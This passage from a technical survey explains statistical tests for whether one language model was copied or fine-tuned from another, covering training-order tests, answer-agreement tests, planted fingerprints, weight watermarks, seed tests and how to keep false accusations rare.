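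The suspect in this experiment was the protected model itself, without any fine-tuning, and it continued the text it received. A chat service usually answers a message instead of continuing it, so its first token provides less information about the training text. The experiment does not show how many queries testing such a service would require.

### A mislabelled model

Kuditipudi and colleagues used the test to correct the public record of a model's training data. The Hugging Face page for EleutherAI's *pythia-2.8b-deduped* (2023), a model researchers often use to study training, lists the deduplicated Pile as the training data. The test gave a p-value of 0.91 against the order of the deduplicated data and 1.2 × 10⁻⁶⁰ against the order of the standard Pile, so they concluded that the model had trained on the standard version.

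*Learning (to reproduce Pythia 2.8b) pretraining* checked this by restarting training from the published initial weights, once on the standard Pile and once on the deduplicated Pile, and comparing the results with EleutherAI's published weights at the same step. In every experiment with the disputed model, training on the standard Pile came closer to the published weights. In the closest reproduction, the distance was 2.36 for the standard Pile and 2.63 for the deduplicated Pile. For a smaller Pythia model whose "deduplicated" label is undisputed, the deduplicated data came closer, as expected. The author calls the evidence "convincing but not conclusive" because no run reproduced the published weights exactly.

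The same investigation found that the files in the repository for the standard 2.8-billion-weight model were copies or near-copies of those of the disputed model. The paper lists a p-value of 5.1 × 10⁻⁶² for the standard model, almost the same as for the supposedly deduplicated one. The two figures probably come from the same or nearly the same weights, so they should not count as two confirmations.

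If the owner's training record does not match the released model, the test will not detect any derivative. Before accusing anyone, the owner can check the record with little effort by running the test on the protected model.

### When only text is available

An owner may see only text that a model wrote, such as posts from a social media account, and be unable to query the model for the probability of a training text. Kuditipudi and colleagues offer two tests for this case, both of which treat the text as fixed and look for signs of the training order in it.

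One test relies on phrases that a model repeats from its training data. The tester builds an index of the runs of up to eight tokens that occurred in each training batch, then counts how many of each batch's runs also occur in the suspicious text. If the text came from a derivative, later batches should have more matches. The tester computes the p-value from the correlation between the number of matches and the order of the batches, and the shuffling proof applies to this p-value.

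The researchers indexed the data from the first 100,000 training steps of the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model trained on deduplicated text. They then generated text with the model at step 100,000 and at later steps of the same run, using the later versions as substitutes for derivatives. The table gives the median p-value over ten trials.

| Further training after step 100,000 | 1.28 million tokens of text | 6.4 million | 19.2 million |
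|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.025 | 0.0020 | 0.00026 |
| 10,000 steps | 0.26 | 0.093 | 0.044 |
| 20,000 steps | 0.30 | 0.084 | 0.087 |
| 30,000 steps | 0.51 | 0.17 | 0.044 |
| 43,000 steps | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.29 |

The paper says the test needs several hundred thousand tokens. That is somewhat optimistic, because the median p-value for the unmodified model was still 0.30 with 640,000 tokens. The test is useless for a single account's posts, but the researchers suggest it might help an owner estimate how much of the text on a whole platform comes from their model. The test also loses power when the text varies little, as it does when a model always picks its most probable words.

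The other test needs far less text but more computing. The owner goes back to a saved copy of the protected model from near the end of training and repeats the last part several times, each time with the remaining data in a new random order. The original model and the retrained ones differ only in that order. The owner then computes the text's likelihood under each of them and the score

*z* = (*L*₀ − *L̄*) / *s*

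where *L*₀ is the average log-likelihood under the original model, and *L̄* and *s* are the mean and standard deviation over the retrained models. Text from a derivative should fit the original order unusually well.

In experiments with TinyStories models of 3 million weights, repeating the last 2% of training was enough to get p-values below 10⁻³ from 320 tokens, or a few paragraphs. When the copier fine-tuned the model on 1% as many documents as the original run used, the test lost its power even with 32,000 tokens. Repeating a larger share of the training makes the test more robust to fine-tuning.

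These p-values are approximate because Kuditipudi and colleagues treat *z* as a draw from a normal distribution. To get an exact p-value, the owner would have to rank the original among the retrained models, and reaching 0.001 would take 999 of them. When they checked the approximation on text from an independently trained TinyStories model, the p-values were conservative, meaning larger than they should be.

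That check doesn't carry over to their larger experiment. For OLMo 2, they used three existing versions of the model that saw the final 50 billion tokens of training in different orders. One version generated the text and the other two served as the retrained models. With 640 tokens of text, the median p-value was 0.0063 for the 1-billion-weight model and 0.0014 for the 7-billion-weight model. But a standard deviation calculated from only two numbers is often far too small by chance, which makes *z* far too large. If the likelihoods themselves are normally distributed, an independent text would give p-values as low as those medians about one time in seven and one time in eight, respectively. An exact ranking among three models cannot give a p-value below 1/3.

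A few hundred tokens are therefore enough for tiny models, but this is unproven for large ones. An owner who wants to use this test against someone should retrain far more than two copies.

### Cost and disclosure

Querying is fairly cheap. In May 2025, Kuditipudi and colleagues estimated the cost of testing a service priced like GPT-4.1 mini, then one of OpenAI's cheaper models. They assumed eight million texts of eight tokens each, or 64 million tokens, which they say is typically enough for a p-value below 10⁻³. Getting the probability of each token after the first takes seven requests per text. That adds up to 224 million input tokens at $0.40 per million and 56 million output tokens at $1.60 per million, for a total of $179.20. The version of OLMo that took 256 million tokens would have cost about four times as much at the same prices. Testing a more expensive model could cost thousands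 of dollars.

The risk that an operator would notice and block the requests may be a bigger obstacle than their cost, since the estimate involves 56 million requests of a few words each. A tester who can download the suspect model avoids this problem, and scoring a million 64-token texts with a 6.9-billion-weight model takes about 75 minutes on one Nvidia A100 processor.

Tests on text alone shift the burden to the owner. The phrase index took up 258 gigabytes and covered less than a fifth of Pythia's training data. Repeating even 1% of a large commercial model's training many times would be very expensive.

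An outsider checking the result needs the training texts and their order. Pythia and OLMo suited these experiments because their developers publish both. Most developers do not, even when they publish weights, because the data might expose them to copyright claims or help competitors. Kuditipudi and colleagues propose that an owner disclose only part of the record, such as the relative order of the Wikipedia articles. The p-value remains valid for any subset the owner chooses without looking at the suspect model's answers, though the test loses power as the subset shrinks. The test also still works after the order is published, unlike one that relies on a secret held-out set. A copier who knows the order still has to overwrite the trace it left in the model, which took heavy retraining in the experiments.

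Partial disclosure still requires an outsider to trust that the order is genuine. A dishonest owner could score some texts with a rival's model, sort them by score and present the sorted list as a training record. The rival's model would match this list almost perfectly, whatever its origin. An owner can rule this out by publishing a cryptographic hash of the full record when training ends. A hash is a short code that anyone can recompute from the file, and nobody can feasibly produce a different file with the same code. It reveals nothing useful about the data, and it later proves that the record existed before the suspect model did. So that outsiders can check a disclosed part, the owner can hash the record in small pieces and publish all the hashes, adding a secret random number to each piece before hashing so that nobody can guess its contents.

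## Testing a model through queries without training records

An owner without a usable record of the training order can still send the same prompts to both models and compare the answers. A fine-tuned model usually still answers much like its parent. But unrelated models can also answer alike, and nobody can prove a limit on how similar their answers may be.

### Independent models that give similar answers

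In Zhu and colleagues' data, the next-word probabilities of some independent models were closer to Llama 2's than those of models derived from it. Code Llama, a derivative, was farther from Llama 2 than the independent Amber was. On a log scale where lower means closer, the distances from Llama 2 ranged from −10.87 to −10.24 for four derivatives and from −11.10 to −8.38 for four independent models. The closest of all eight was Meta's original Llama, an independent model. Any threshold that flags all four derivatives also flags three of the four independent models.

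Kuditipudi and colleagues found the same problem with a simpler measure, the share of prompts on which two models choose the same next token. They compared several models with the 1.4-billion-weight Pythia model. Two of its fine-tuned versions agreed with it on 82% and 77% of prompts. The deduplicated Pythia model of the same size, which EleutherAI trained separately, fell between the two at 80%. Ten models from other families agreed on 49% to 65%. The two Pythia models have the same architecture and were trained on nearly the same texts, which is apparently enough to make them as similar as a model and its fine-tuned version.

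### Comparing the suspect with reference models

Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, do without a fixed threshold. They test whether the suspect agrees with the protected model more often than it agrees with any of a set of reference models. The tester

1. collects unfinished sentences whose next word is hard to guess, such as "Scholars carefully examined the fragile";
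2. sends each one to the suspect, the protected model and the reference models, and records the most probable next token from each;
3. calculates the share of prompts on which the suspect and the protected model agree, and the same share for the suspect and each reference model;
4. tests, for each reference model, whether the first share is significantly larger than the second;
5. reports a derivative only if the difference is significant for every reference model.

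The test sentences have to be hard to guess. Almost every model continues "To be or not to" with "be", so agreement on that word is not evidence that one model was fine-tuned from another.

Step 4 uses a z-test for two proportions. If μ is the agreement with the protected model, μᵢ the agreement with reference model *i*, μ̄ their average and *T* the number of prompts, a standard version is

*z* = (μ − μᵢ) / √(2μ̄(1 − μ̄)/*T*)

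Suppose a suspect model agrees with the protected model on 620 of 1,000 prompts and with the closest reference model on 540. Then *z* ≈ 0.08/0.022 ≈ 3.6, and the p-value is about 0.00015. This formula treats the two shares as if they came from separate samples of prompts. Because both shares come from the same prompts, some of which are easy for every model, a paired comparison would usually have more power.

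Ten reference models give ten p-values, so Nikolić and colleagues apply the Holm–Bonferroni correction. The smallest p-value must be at most 0.05/10, the next at most 0.05/9, and so on up to the largest, at most 0.05. Since every comparison has to succeed anyway, the result usually depends on the largest p-value, and the correction makes the rule only slightly stricter.

A second version handles a suspect whose parent is unknown. The tester finds which of the candidate parents and reference models agrees most with the suspect. If that model is a reference model, the test ends without a finding. If it is a candidate, the tester compares it with all the others in the same way.

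### Precision and recall

Nikolić and colleagues tried this second version on two collections from Hugging Face. One had ten base models, each with roughly 1 to 4 billion weights, and 100 derivatives. The other had 57 base models, each with fewer than 1 billion weights, and 383 derivatives. They identified some of the 383 only from model names, descriptions or similar weights. Precision is the share of reported derivatives that were correct, and recall, or power, is the share of true derivatives that the test found.

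| Prompts per model | Larger models: precision | Larger models: recall | Smaller models: precision | Smaller models: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.56 |
| 1,000 | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.68 |
| 2,000 | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.77 |

With 3,000 prompts, recall was 89% for the larger models and 82% for the smaller ones. Overall, precision was 90% to 95% and recall was 80% to 90%. Recall could not have been much higher because the test can identify only the most similar model as the parent, and that model was the true parent for 93% of the larger derivatives and 89% of the smaller ones.

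When the tester already suspected a particular parent, precision was close to 100%. This figure overstates how well the test would work in a real dispute, because the wrong parents in the experiment were picked at random from the collection, whereas an owner who accuses someone has usually noticed a resemblance first.

In September 2026 another group, Li, Zeng and colleagues, reran the test on newer and larger models. Their paper, *Witness Overlap* (2026), is mainly about telling a parent model from its child, and they used the test as a first step to find related models. On 176 models from 16 families, it found 146 of the 160 related pairs (91% recall) and reported one false positive among 2,400 unrelated pairs (a rate of 0.04%).

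The 2,400 unrelated pairs come from comparing each of the 160 derivatives with the base models of the 15 other families. The same models recur across pairs, so these are not 2,400 independent trials. Most pairs are probably easy to tell apart, because models from different families tend to differ in both architecture and training data. The rerun is good evidence that the test rarely confuses, for example, a Mistral derivative with a Llama one, but it is much weaker evidence about similar networks that two developers trained on similar data.

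### What the p-value is conditional on

Only the sample of prompts is random in this calculation; the models, the reference set and the kind of sentence in the prompts are fixed. A p-value of 0.001 means that if, over all prompts of this kind, the suspect agreed with the protected model no more often than with a given reference model, a gap this large would appear in one in a thousand samples of prompts. It does not mean that one in a thousand independent models would look this much like the protected model. The tests based on initialisation and training order do support that kind of claim, because their random element is a choice the owner made during training.

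This explains why precision in the table falls as the number of prompts grows, even though more data normally makes a test more accurate. More prompts allow the test to detect smaller differences in agreement, and some of those differences are real but have causes other than fine-tuning. For example, two models may be slightly more alike than the rest because their developers trained them on the same web pages.

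Kuditipudi and colleagues applied the test to the standard and deduplicated 1.4-billion-weight Pythia models, with the ten base models from the original study as reference models. The test gave a p-value of 9.6 × 10⁻⁶, which is strong but false evidence that these two independent models were related. Sending more prompts would not have helped, because at the same rates of agreement, the formula above gives a p-value of about 10⁻¹⁴ for 1,000 prompts.

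This setup was unfavorable to the test, since the ten reference models included no other Pythia model and the prompts came from the Pile, the source of both models' training data. Nikolić and colleagues recommend reference models that match the protected model's domain and abilities, and they had commercial chatbots write sentences to use as prompts. But even on those sentences, two sizes of GPT-2 chose the same token 64% of the time, compared with an average of 33% for pairs of base models in the collection. Good reference models are as scarce for this test as for the training-order test, and here a poor choice can lead to a false accusation.

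Nikolić and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot calculate a bound on errors from a poor reference set, but they measured the effect of shrinking the set. With four reference models picked at random, precision was 55% for the larger models and below 10% for the smaller ones, which include specialised models for tasks such as medicine and coding. Including a reference model that itself descends from the protected model causes the opposite error. That reference model will agree with the suspect about as often as the protected model does, so the test will miss a real copy.

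They also reduced the number of queries needed by drawing 64 candidates for each prompt and keeping the one on which the known models disagreed most. About 500 such prompts were as effective as 3,000 random ones. But the selected prompts are no longer independent draws, so the z-test loses what guarantee it had. A tester who needs a p-value for a dispute is better off using random prompts, even though they require more queries.

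### Several possible ancestors

A suspect model may have more than one ancestor, such as a base model and a fine-tuned version of it. Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) look for all of them at once in *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models*. For each candidate, the tester calculates the average distance between its answers and the suspect's, for example the share of prompts on which their next tokens differ. The test statistic measures how far the closest candidate's distance is below the average for all candidates, relative to the variation from prompt to prompt.

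To get a p-value, the tester shuffles the distances among the candidates separately for each prompt and recalculates the statistic, 1,000 times in the published experiments. If the real value is unusually low compared with the shuffled ones, the closest candidate goes into the provenance set, and the tester repeats the procedure with the remaining candidates until none is unusually close. This can happen in the first round, which leaves the set empty.

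The word "provable" in the title refers to a guarantee about missed ancestors. As the number of prompts grows, the set contains every true ancestor with probability at least 1 − α, where the tester chooses α, such as 0.05. The guarantee does not limit false accusations, since a procedure that always returned every candidate would also meet it.

The proof also defines a true ancestor as a candidate with the smallest expected distance to the suspect. This assumes that the ancestor is the closest model, which Nikolić's team found to be false for 7% to 11% of derivatives. If a grandparent is farther from the suspect than the parent is, the definition excludes it, so the guarantee does not cover it.

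Qiu and colleagues prove that, for large numbers of prompts, the p-value is valid when all the candidates are equally close to the suspect, but unrelated models rarely are. In the Pythia comparison, the ten unrelated models agreed with Pythia at rates from 49% to 65%. With enough prompts, the closest model in such a group should stand out from the average even though none is an ancestor.

The procedure did better in experiments than this theory gives reason to expect. On models from a collection of 455, with up to 3 billion weights, it usually returned an empty set when no candidate was an ancestor. When two of 50 candidates were ancestors, it found both in 96% of cases, and the average set had 2.1 members. The default was 100,000 prompts, which are inexpensive to produce, since generating 114,543 sentences with ten commercial and open models cost $22.14. These results are a better reason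 to trust the method than the theorem is, and they come from the same kind of public models on which the older test also does well.

Qiu and colleagues also propose using the procedure's first p-value as a "Non-Infringement Score" for a developer who denies copying. The score averaged above 0.85 for suspects with no ancestor among the candidates and nearly zero for those with one. An accused developer can reasonably cite a high score, but it means only that no candidate stood out, which would also happen if the suspect had been heavily fine-tuned or the candidate list omitted its real parent.

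### Multiple-choice questions that the parent gets wrong

Many suspect models are chat services, which wrap every message in a template that marks it as a user's turn and usually reply to an unfinished sentence instead of continuing it. *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) reports how this affects the Nikolić test, using the AUC, the probability that a related pair scores higher than an unrelated one (0.5 is chance). The AUC was 0.988 when every model received raw prompts, but 0.556 when each received them through its recommended interface, which for many was a chat template.

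Stemma, their own method from July 2026, replaces open-ended sentences with multiple-choice questions, so that differences in wording matter less. It assumes that the owner can read the protected model's next-token scores, while the suspect need only return text. The owner starts with 3,000 questions from MMLU, the public knowledge test, and keeps 40 on which the protected model

- chooses the same wrong answer consistently when the options change places;
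- prefers that answer by a wide margin;
- differs from an unrelated background model.

Wrong answers are more informative because capable models mostly agree on the right ones. Requiring a wide margin makes it more likely that the choice will survive fine-tuning. The tester then asks the suspect model each of the 40 questions four times, with the options in a different order each time, and counts how many of the 160 answers match the protected model's choice. An answer that the software cannot read as a choice counts as a mismatch.

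In an example with Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, selecting the questions widened the gap between its instruction-tuned version and the unrelated Qwen3-1.7B. On 40 random questions, the instruction-tuned version made the same choice as Qwen2.5-7B 32 times, and Qwen3-1.7B did so 21 times. On 40 selected questions, the counts were 39 and 10.

Zhang and colleagues tested Stemma on 770 pairs drawn from 56 public models; 98 of the pairs were related. The models had between 1.7 and 14 billion weights and included merged, quantised and distilled versions. Stemma's AUC was 0.967, and it detected 87.8% of related pairs at a false-positive rate of 1%. On a further 1,260 pairs that involved changes such as role-play instructions, added documents and different sampling settings, the detection rate was 93.5%. Building the fingerprint took about four and a half minutes, and checking a suspect model took 38 seconds.

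The 1% false positive rate is estimated from 672 unrelated pairs, so the threshold depends on about seven of them. Three of the seven groups of models are Qwen families with similar designs and training recipes, which makes these negatives harder and more realistic than those in most such studies. Stemma gives a score, not a p-value. Treating the 160 answers as independent guesses with a one-in-four chance of matching would not give a valid p-value, because a model tends to give the same answer to all four arrangements of a question, and unrelated models often choose the same tempting wrong option.

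The experiments also assume a provider who does not try to evade this test. Since the questions come from a public collection, someone who knew the method could train a copied model to answer them differently. Zhang and colleagues suggest mixing several collections or writing private questions.

### Testing whether two services run the same model

*Model Equality Testing* (2025) uses the opposite null hypothesis, that two services give the same output distribution, so a small p-value is evidence that they differ. This test suits a customer who pays for a particular open-weight model and suspects the provider has substituted a cheaper or compressed version.

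An equality test, which checks whether two models have the same output distribution, can't settle a dispute about fine-tuning. Fine-tuning changes the output distribution, so given enough queries, the test should reject the null hypothesis for a parent and its derivative as firmly as for two unrelated models. An accused company would be misusing the test if it presented a rejection as proof of independence. A large p-value can mean that the two services run the same model or that the tester sent too few queries. The test would fit the accusation that Moonshot forwarded its customers' requests to Claude, at least if the company forwarded every request in the sample. If it forwarded only some, the answers would come from a mixture of Claude and Moonshot's own model, and their distribution would differ from Claude's.

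### Fingerprints that the owner plants

All these comparisons depend on similarities that arise without planning. An owner can also prepare a test before release by fine-tuning the model to give set answers to secret prompts, which unrelated models should not give. To check a suspect model, the owner sends it the secret prompts and counts the set answers.

A planted fingerprint can have an exact false-positive rate if the owner draws the answers at random. Suppose that the owner writes ten secret prompts and, for each of them, draws the answer from a list of 1,000 words. An independent model can't do better than a one-in-1,000 chance on any prompt, whatever its training, because the owner's draw had nothing to do with it. With *n* prompts and a chance *q* on each, the probability of at least *k* matches is at most

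*n*! / (*k*!(*n* − *k*)!) × *q*ᵏ

The probability of two matches out of ten by chance is about 45 × 0.001², or 0.000045. Kuditipudi and colleagues mention another design, which makes the model memorise a random string of zeros and ones. A suspect model that was only guessing would continue the string correctly at 30 or more of 40 positions about once in 900 attempts.

The calculation fails if the owner picks the answers by hand, because a word that seems strange to the owner may be a natural reply for some model. The owner then has to estimate the rate of chance matches by trying the prompts on reference models. The calculation also fails if all ten prompts share a single answer, since ten matches are then little stronger evidence than one. The owner has to choose the prompts and answers before testing the suspect model. Otherwise a dishonest accuser could question a rival's model, note its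 odder replies and present them as a fingerprint. Publishing a cryptographic hash of the list when the model is released prevents this, as it does for a training record.

Fine-tuning wears away the planted answers, but it cannot make an independent model match, so it does not cause false positives. Nikolić and colleagues describe planted marks as having limited robustness to ordinary customisation. Deployment can also hide the answers, because a different prompt template or sampling setting may alter an answer slightly, and an exact-match check will then miss it. This is a reason to plant many prompts with independent answers. In the example above, an owner could lose eight of the ten and still have strong evidence.

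A determined adversary can defeat many planted fingerprints by filtering out unusual queries and answers or by training the behaviour away. A missing fingerprint therefore does not show that a model is independent of the owner's.

### Prompts optimised to provoke an answer

An owner can't plant anything in copies of a model that other people have already downloaded, but can search for prompts that make the unmodified model produce a chosen answer. An algorithm starts with an arbitrary prompt, replaces tokens one at a time and keeps the replacements that make the chosen answer more probable. The resulting prompts often look like gibberish. The owner sends them to the suspect model and counts how often the chosen answer appears.

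The LLMPrint method optimises prompts so that the protected model is more likely to output one token of a pair than the other. It then counts the pairs for which the suspect model is also more likely to output the same token.

For optimised prompts, the owner has to estimate the false-positive rate from reference models, which are difficult to choose. The calculation used for planted answers does not apply, even if the owner draws the chosen answers at random. A planted answer is stored only in the weights, so the secret prompt gives an independent model no information about it. An optimised prompt is built to push a model toward the chosen answer, and it may push an unrelated model the same way.

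Kuditipudi and colleagues cite results from ProFLingo, an earlier method, on two versions of Mistral-7B that they consider independent. ProFLingo's developers optimised prompts to draw target responses from the first version. The second version gave the target response to 70% of these prompts, a higher rate than any model fine-tuned from the first. The developers classed the two versions as related, perhaps through shared training data.

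Results for LLMPrint vary with the conditions. In Qiu and colleagues' pairwise experiment on the larger models from Nikolić's collection, it had a precision of 0.92 and a recall of 0.97. In the main Stemma experiment, where many of the suspect models received their questions through chat templates, its AUC was 0.516, hardly better than guessing. Fine-tuning also weakens optimised prompts, because the algorithm finds a prompt that works on one exact set of weights, and that prompt may stop working when the weights change.

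### Watermarks trained into the weights

A newer kind of planted fingerprint spreads the evidence over ordinary-looking text. It is based on text watermarking, in which software biases a model's word choices. At each step, the software uses a secret key and the preceding token or tokens to divide the vocabulary into a "green" part, often a quarter of all tokens, and a "red" part. It then raises the scores of the green tokens slightly, so the text contains more of them than expected by chance.

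Software of this kind is no use against someone who has downloaded the model and runs it without the watermark. The owner therefore trains the model to imitate its own watermarked output, so that the habit is in the weights. To limit the damage, the owner does this for one type of text only, such as French. To check a suspect, the owner sends it French prompts, combines the answers and calculates

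*z* = (*N* − γ*L*) / √(γ(1 − γ)*L*)

where *L* is the number of tokens, *N* the number of green ones and γ the green share of the vocabulary. With 1,000 tokens and γ = 0.25, an unmarked model should produce about 250 green tokens. If the suspect produces 320, *z* is 5.1, and the normal curve gives a p-value of about 2 in 10 million. The owner counts a repeated combination of tokens only once, because similar answers would otherwise supply the same evidence many times over.

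The secret key serves the same purpose as the random answers in the earlier example. If the owner draws it at random, an independent model can favour the green tokens only by chance, even if it writes very unusual French. The p-value is still approximate because it relies on the normal curve and treats the tokens as independent. If a rival trained a new model on the protected model's French answers, that model might also learn to favour the green tokens, because the owner used the same kind of training to plant the preference. A positive result would then point to distillation, not copied weights.

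This approach damages the model more than earlier work reported. In *Language Model Fingerprinting Requires Rethinking Watermark Teachers*, Hwang, Nasery and colleagues (October 2026) repeated an earlier French fingerprint of Meta's Llama 3.1-8B. The model's accuracy on French benchmark questions fell only from 0.64 to 0.61. But when it wrote stories in French, its perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is under a language model, rose from 4.63 to 28.27. Another language model, acting as a judge, scored the original at 7.76 and the fingerprinted version at 3.73. The earlier evaluation missed this damage because the figure it reported as perplexity was actually the average entropy of the model's predictions.

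With the watermark at half strength, perplexity was still more than twice the original model's. At quarter strength, the evidence fell below the detection threshold in the worst of the conditions tested, which included different sampling settings, quantisation, pruning and fine-tuning.

Hwang and colleagues argue that the watermark is this strong because it was designed to be detectable in a single short passage of text. The owner of a model can pool answers to many questions, so the signal can be much sparser. The paper proposes near-tie restriction, which raises the score of a green token only if the model already scored it almost as highly as its first choice, so the watermark has no effect where one word is clearly right.

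During verification, the owner runs the answers through the original model and counts only the positions where that model's two best tokens were nearly tied. This selection does not favour green tokens, because the ties don't depend on the secret key. Hwang and colleagues report better text quality at a given level of detectability across several models, including after common deployment changes. However, ordinary users make those changes, whereas a copier who knows the fingerprint is in the French text can target it by training on French.

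## Keeping false accusations rare

When a test has no proven false-positive rate, researchers check that its p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1 on models they know to be independent. The reliability of this check depends on which models they pick.

### Twins trained on the same data

The independently trained models that are hardest to distinguish from fine-tunes are twins, which share their training data and recipe but started from different random weights. Zhu and colleagues ran the double matching and their other three tests on one such pair, two OLMo models, at the same four points in training.

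| Training tokens | Matched weights | Matched activations | Distance (shuffling test) | Double matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 0.641 | 0.119 | 0.07 | 0.809 |
| 1 billion | 0.789 | 0.483 | 0.06 | 0.443 |
| 10 billion | 0.707 | 0.277 | 0.93 | 0.343 |
| 18 billion | 0.819 | 0.141 | 0.64 | 0.027 |

One of the sixteen p-values is below 0.05, and chance alone should put 16 × 0.05 = 0.8 of them there. If the p-values were independent, at least one would fall below 0.05 in 1 − 0.95¹⁶ = 56% of such experiments. They are not quite independent because they all come from the same two training runs, but this doesn't change the expected number. Nine are below 0.5 and seven are above it, which is also about what an even spread would give. The tests in the first three columns already have proofs behind them, so the experiment is mainly useful for checking the double matching.

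The distance between the twins' next-word probabilities ranged from −11.81 to −11.03 on Zhu and colleagues' log scale, so the twins were closer to each other than any of the four derivatives was to Llama 2. A threshold set to catch those derivatives would have flagged the twins at every stage.

In *TokenPrint*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) found the same problem in fully trained models. They sent 250 fixed prompts to 32 models, took each model's 20 most probable next tokens, and measured how much the lists overlapped. The average overlap was 0.39 for three pairs in which one model was fine-tuned from the other, 0.22 for 418 pairs with no documented relationship, and 0.48 for three pairs of Pythia models, which share their training data but no weights. Any threshold low enough to catch all three fine-tuned pairs would also have flagged all three Pythia pairs.

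The effect also occurs between models from different developers. Cerebras, an American chip company, trained its own models on the Pile, the dataset used to train Pythia, but with a different tokenizer and training recipe. After a correction for vocabulary that any two models share, their overlap with Pythia was 0.35, compared with 0.15 for unrelated models. A tester who relies on outputs therefore needs reference models trained on the same data as the protected model.

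Models trained on exactly the same data can still be told apart in principle. In *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models* (2025), Suzuki, Ri and Takase report that generated text can reveal which model wrote it even when the candidates differ only in their random seeds.

Some weight comparisons also produce false matches between independent models with similar training. Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SeedPrints*, trained two small Llama-style models on the same text collection from different seeds, then trained both further on children's stories. They compared the second fine-tuned model with the first model's base using PDF, which measures how the spread of the attention weights varies from layer to layer. The two models were independent, but they scored 0.950, well above the threshold of 0.8. A true derivative, trained further on computer code, scored only 0.489. In this experiment,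 PDF scores depended more on the training data than on whether one model was derived from the other.

### Many tests

The 21 Llama-type models that Zhu and colleagues compared include 141 independent pairs. A tester who flags every p-value below 0.05 should expect about 7 false alarms (141 × 0.05), even if the test works perfectly.

The Bonferroni correction limits the chance of any false alarm by dividing the threshold by the number of tests. With 141 tests and an overall limit of 0.05, a p-value must be at most 0.05/141 ≈ 0.00035 to count as significant. The chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances, so the chance of any false alarm is at most 141 × (0.05/141) = 0.05, even if the tests are related. Multiplying every p-value by 141 and keeping the threshold at 0.05 gives the same result.

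Li, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Are Born Biased*, show how much the correction can matter. They fed 10,000 random sequences to small, untrained Llama-style models and recorded the token each model predicted next. In one model, the most frequent token came up six times. If all 32,000 tokens in Llama 2's vocabulary were equally likely, a given token would come up about 0.3 times on average, and the chance of it coming up six or more times would be about one in a million. But the researchers chose this token because it was the most frequent of the 32,000, and the corrected p-value was 0.03.

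The correction reduces power only slightly when true derivatives have p-values far below one in a million, as they do in the matching tests. It is a bigger problem for the shuffling test, where no pair could reach 0.00035 with the 99 copies that Zhu and colleagues used, however close the models were. Reaching that threshold takes at least 2,819 copies.

Pairs that share a model are not independent. If one of the 21 models is unusual in a way that causes errors, a test may be wrong about all of that model's pairs. The expected number of false alarms is still seven, but the actual number can vary much more than it would for 141 independent pairs. Wu and colleagues faced this problem when testing whether models from the same family are more alike than models from different families. Their 32 models form 496 pairs. They shuffled the family labels among the 32 models 10,000 times and recalculated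 the gap in similarity each time, rather than treating the pairs as 496 independent observations.

### Base rates

Suppose that an owner screens 10,000 public models, of which 100 are derivatives of the protected model, with a test that catches every derivative.

| Threshold | Expected false alarms among the 9,900 independent models | Derivatives caught | Share of flagged models that are innocent |
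|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 495 | 100 | 83% |
| 0.01 | 99 | 100 | 50% |
| 0.0001 | 1 | 100 | 1% |
| 0.000001 | 0.01 | 100 | 0.01% |

At a threshold of 0.05, five out of six accusations would be false. At a threshold of one in a million, the owner would expect about one false accusation in a hundred repeats of the whole screening.

Screening on this scale is realistic. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) reports that Hugging Face hosted 2.9 million repositories in July 2026, and that an earlier survey found more than 60% of the models there did not document a parent. Even with a false-positive rate of one in a million, testing every repository would produce about three false alarms.

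The table also shows why a p-value is not the probability that the suspect is innocent. The p-value is calculated as if the models were independent, so it cannot also express how likely they are to be independent. For that, a tester needs to know how plausible copying was before the test:

odds of copying after a positive result = odds before × power / threshold

In the screening example, the odds that a suspect was copied are 100 to 9,900, or 1 to 99, before the test. A positive result from a test with a power of 1 and a threshold of 0.05 raises them to 20 to 99, a probability of 17%. If a former employee of the suspect's developer had already reported the copying, and the owner considered it as likely as not, the same result would raise the probability to 95%. An owner who found the suspect by screening should therefore demand a much smaller p-value than one who already had other evidence.

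A p-value just below the threshold can be evidence that the suspect model is independent. Independent models have p-values between 0.01 and 0.05 in 4% of cases. If only 0.2% of derivatives fall in that range, because nearly all have far smaller p-values, then a p-value in the range is 20 times as common among independent models as among derivatives. This reasoning applies to the matching tests on ordinary derivatives, where all 69 related pairs had p-values at the lower limit of computer arithmetic. It does not apply to weaker tests such as the training-order test, which gave 0.027 for one small Pythia derivative.

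Once the p-value threshold is small enough, coincidence is no longer the main cause of false accusations. If one pair of models in ten thousand has nearly identical weights for some reason other than copying, a p-value of 10⁻³⁰⁰ does not rule that reason out.

### Shared seeds

Two models trained independently can resemble each other because they share a random seed, which can happen when both teams leave the default unchanged in the same public training code.

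The effect of a seed lasts because an untrained network already predicts some tokens more often than others. Li, Tong and colleagues found that an untrained GPT-2-type model with 1.2 billion weights predicted the same token after 10% of random sequences of 1,024 tokens, and that changing the seed changed the token. They attribute this to the asymmetric activation functions in the network's MLPs, which push the internal representations of all inputs in one direction that depends on the random weights. The attention layers strengthen the effect by averaging over the sequence.

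SeedPrints tests whether a trained model started from a particular set of initial weights. The tester

1. feeds the same random inputs to the two models;
2. finds the outputs that each model scores lowest on average, and keeps those that are on both lists;
3. measures, for each of these outputs, whether the inputs that raise its relative score in one model also raise it in the other, using a rank correlation;
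4. checks whether these correlations are higher than those between two tables of random numbers.

Someone has to supply the seed and the code so that the tester can regenerate the initial weights, because the method does not search for an unknown seed.

Tong and colleagues trained small models from four seeds on about 10 billion tokens each, with the same data in the same order. They used a t-test on the models' internal representations to compare each trained Llama-style model with its own initial weights, and got p-values between 6 × 10⁻⁴ and 4 × 10⁻¹⁰. Comparisons with another seed's initial weights gave p-values from 0.035 to 0.43. These were all above their threshold of 0.01, so they made no false accusations.

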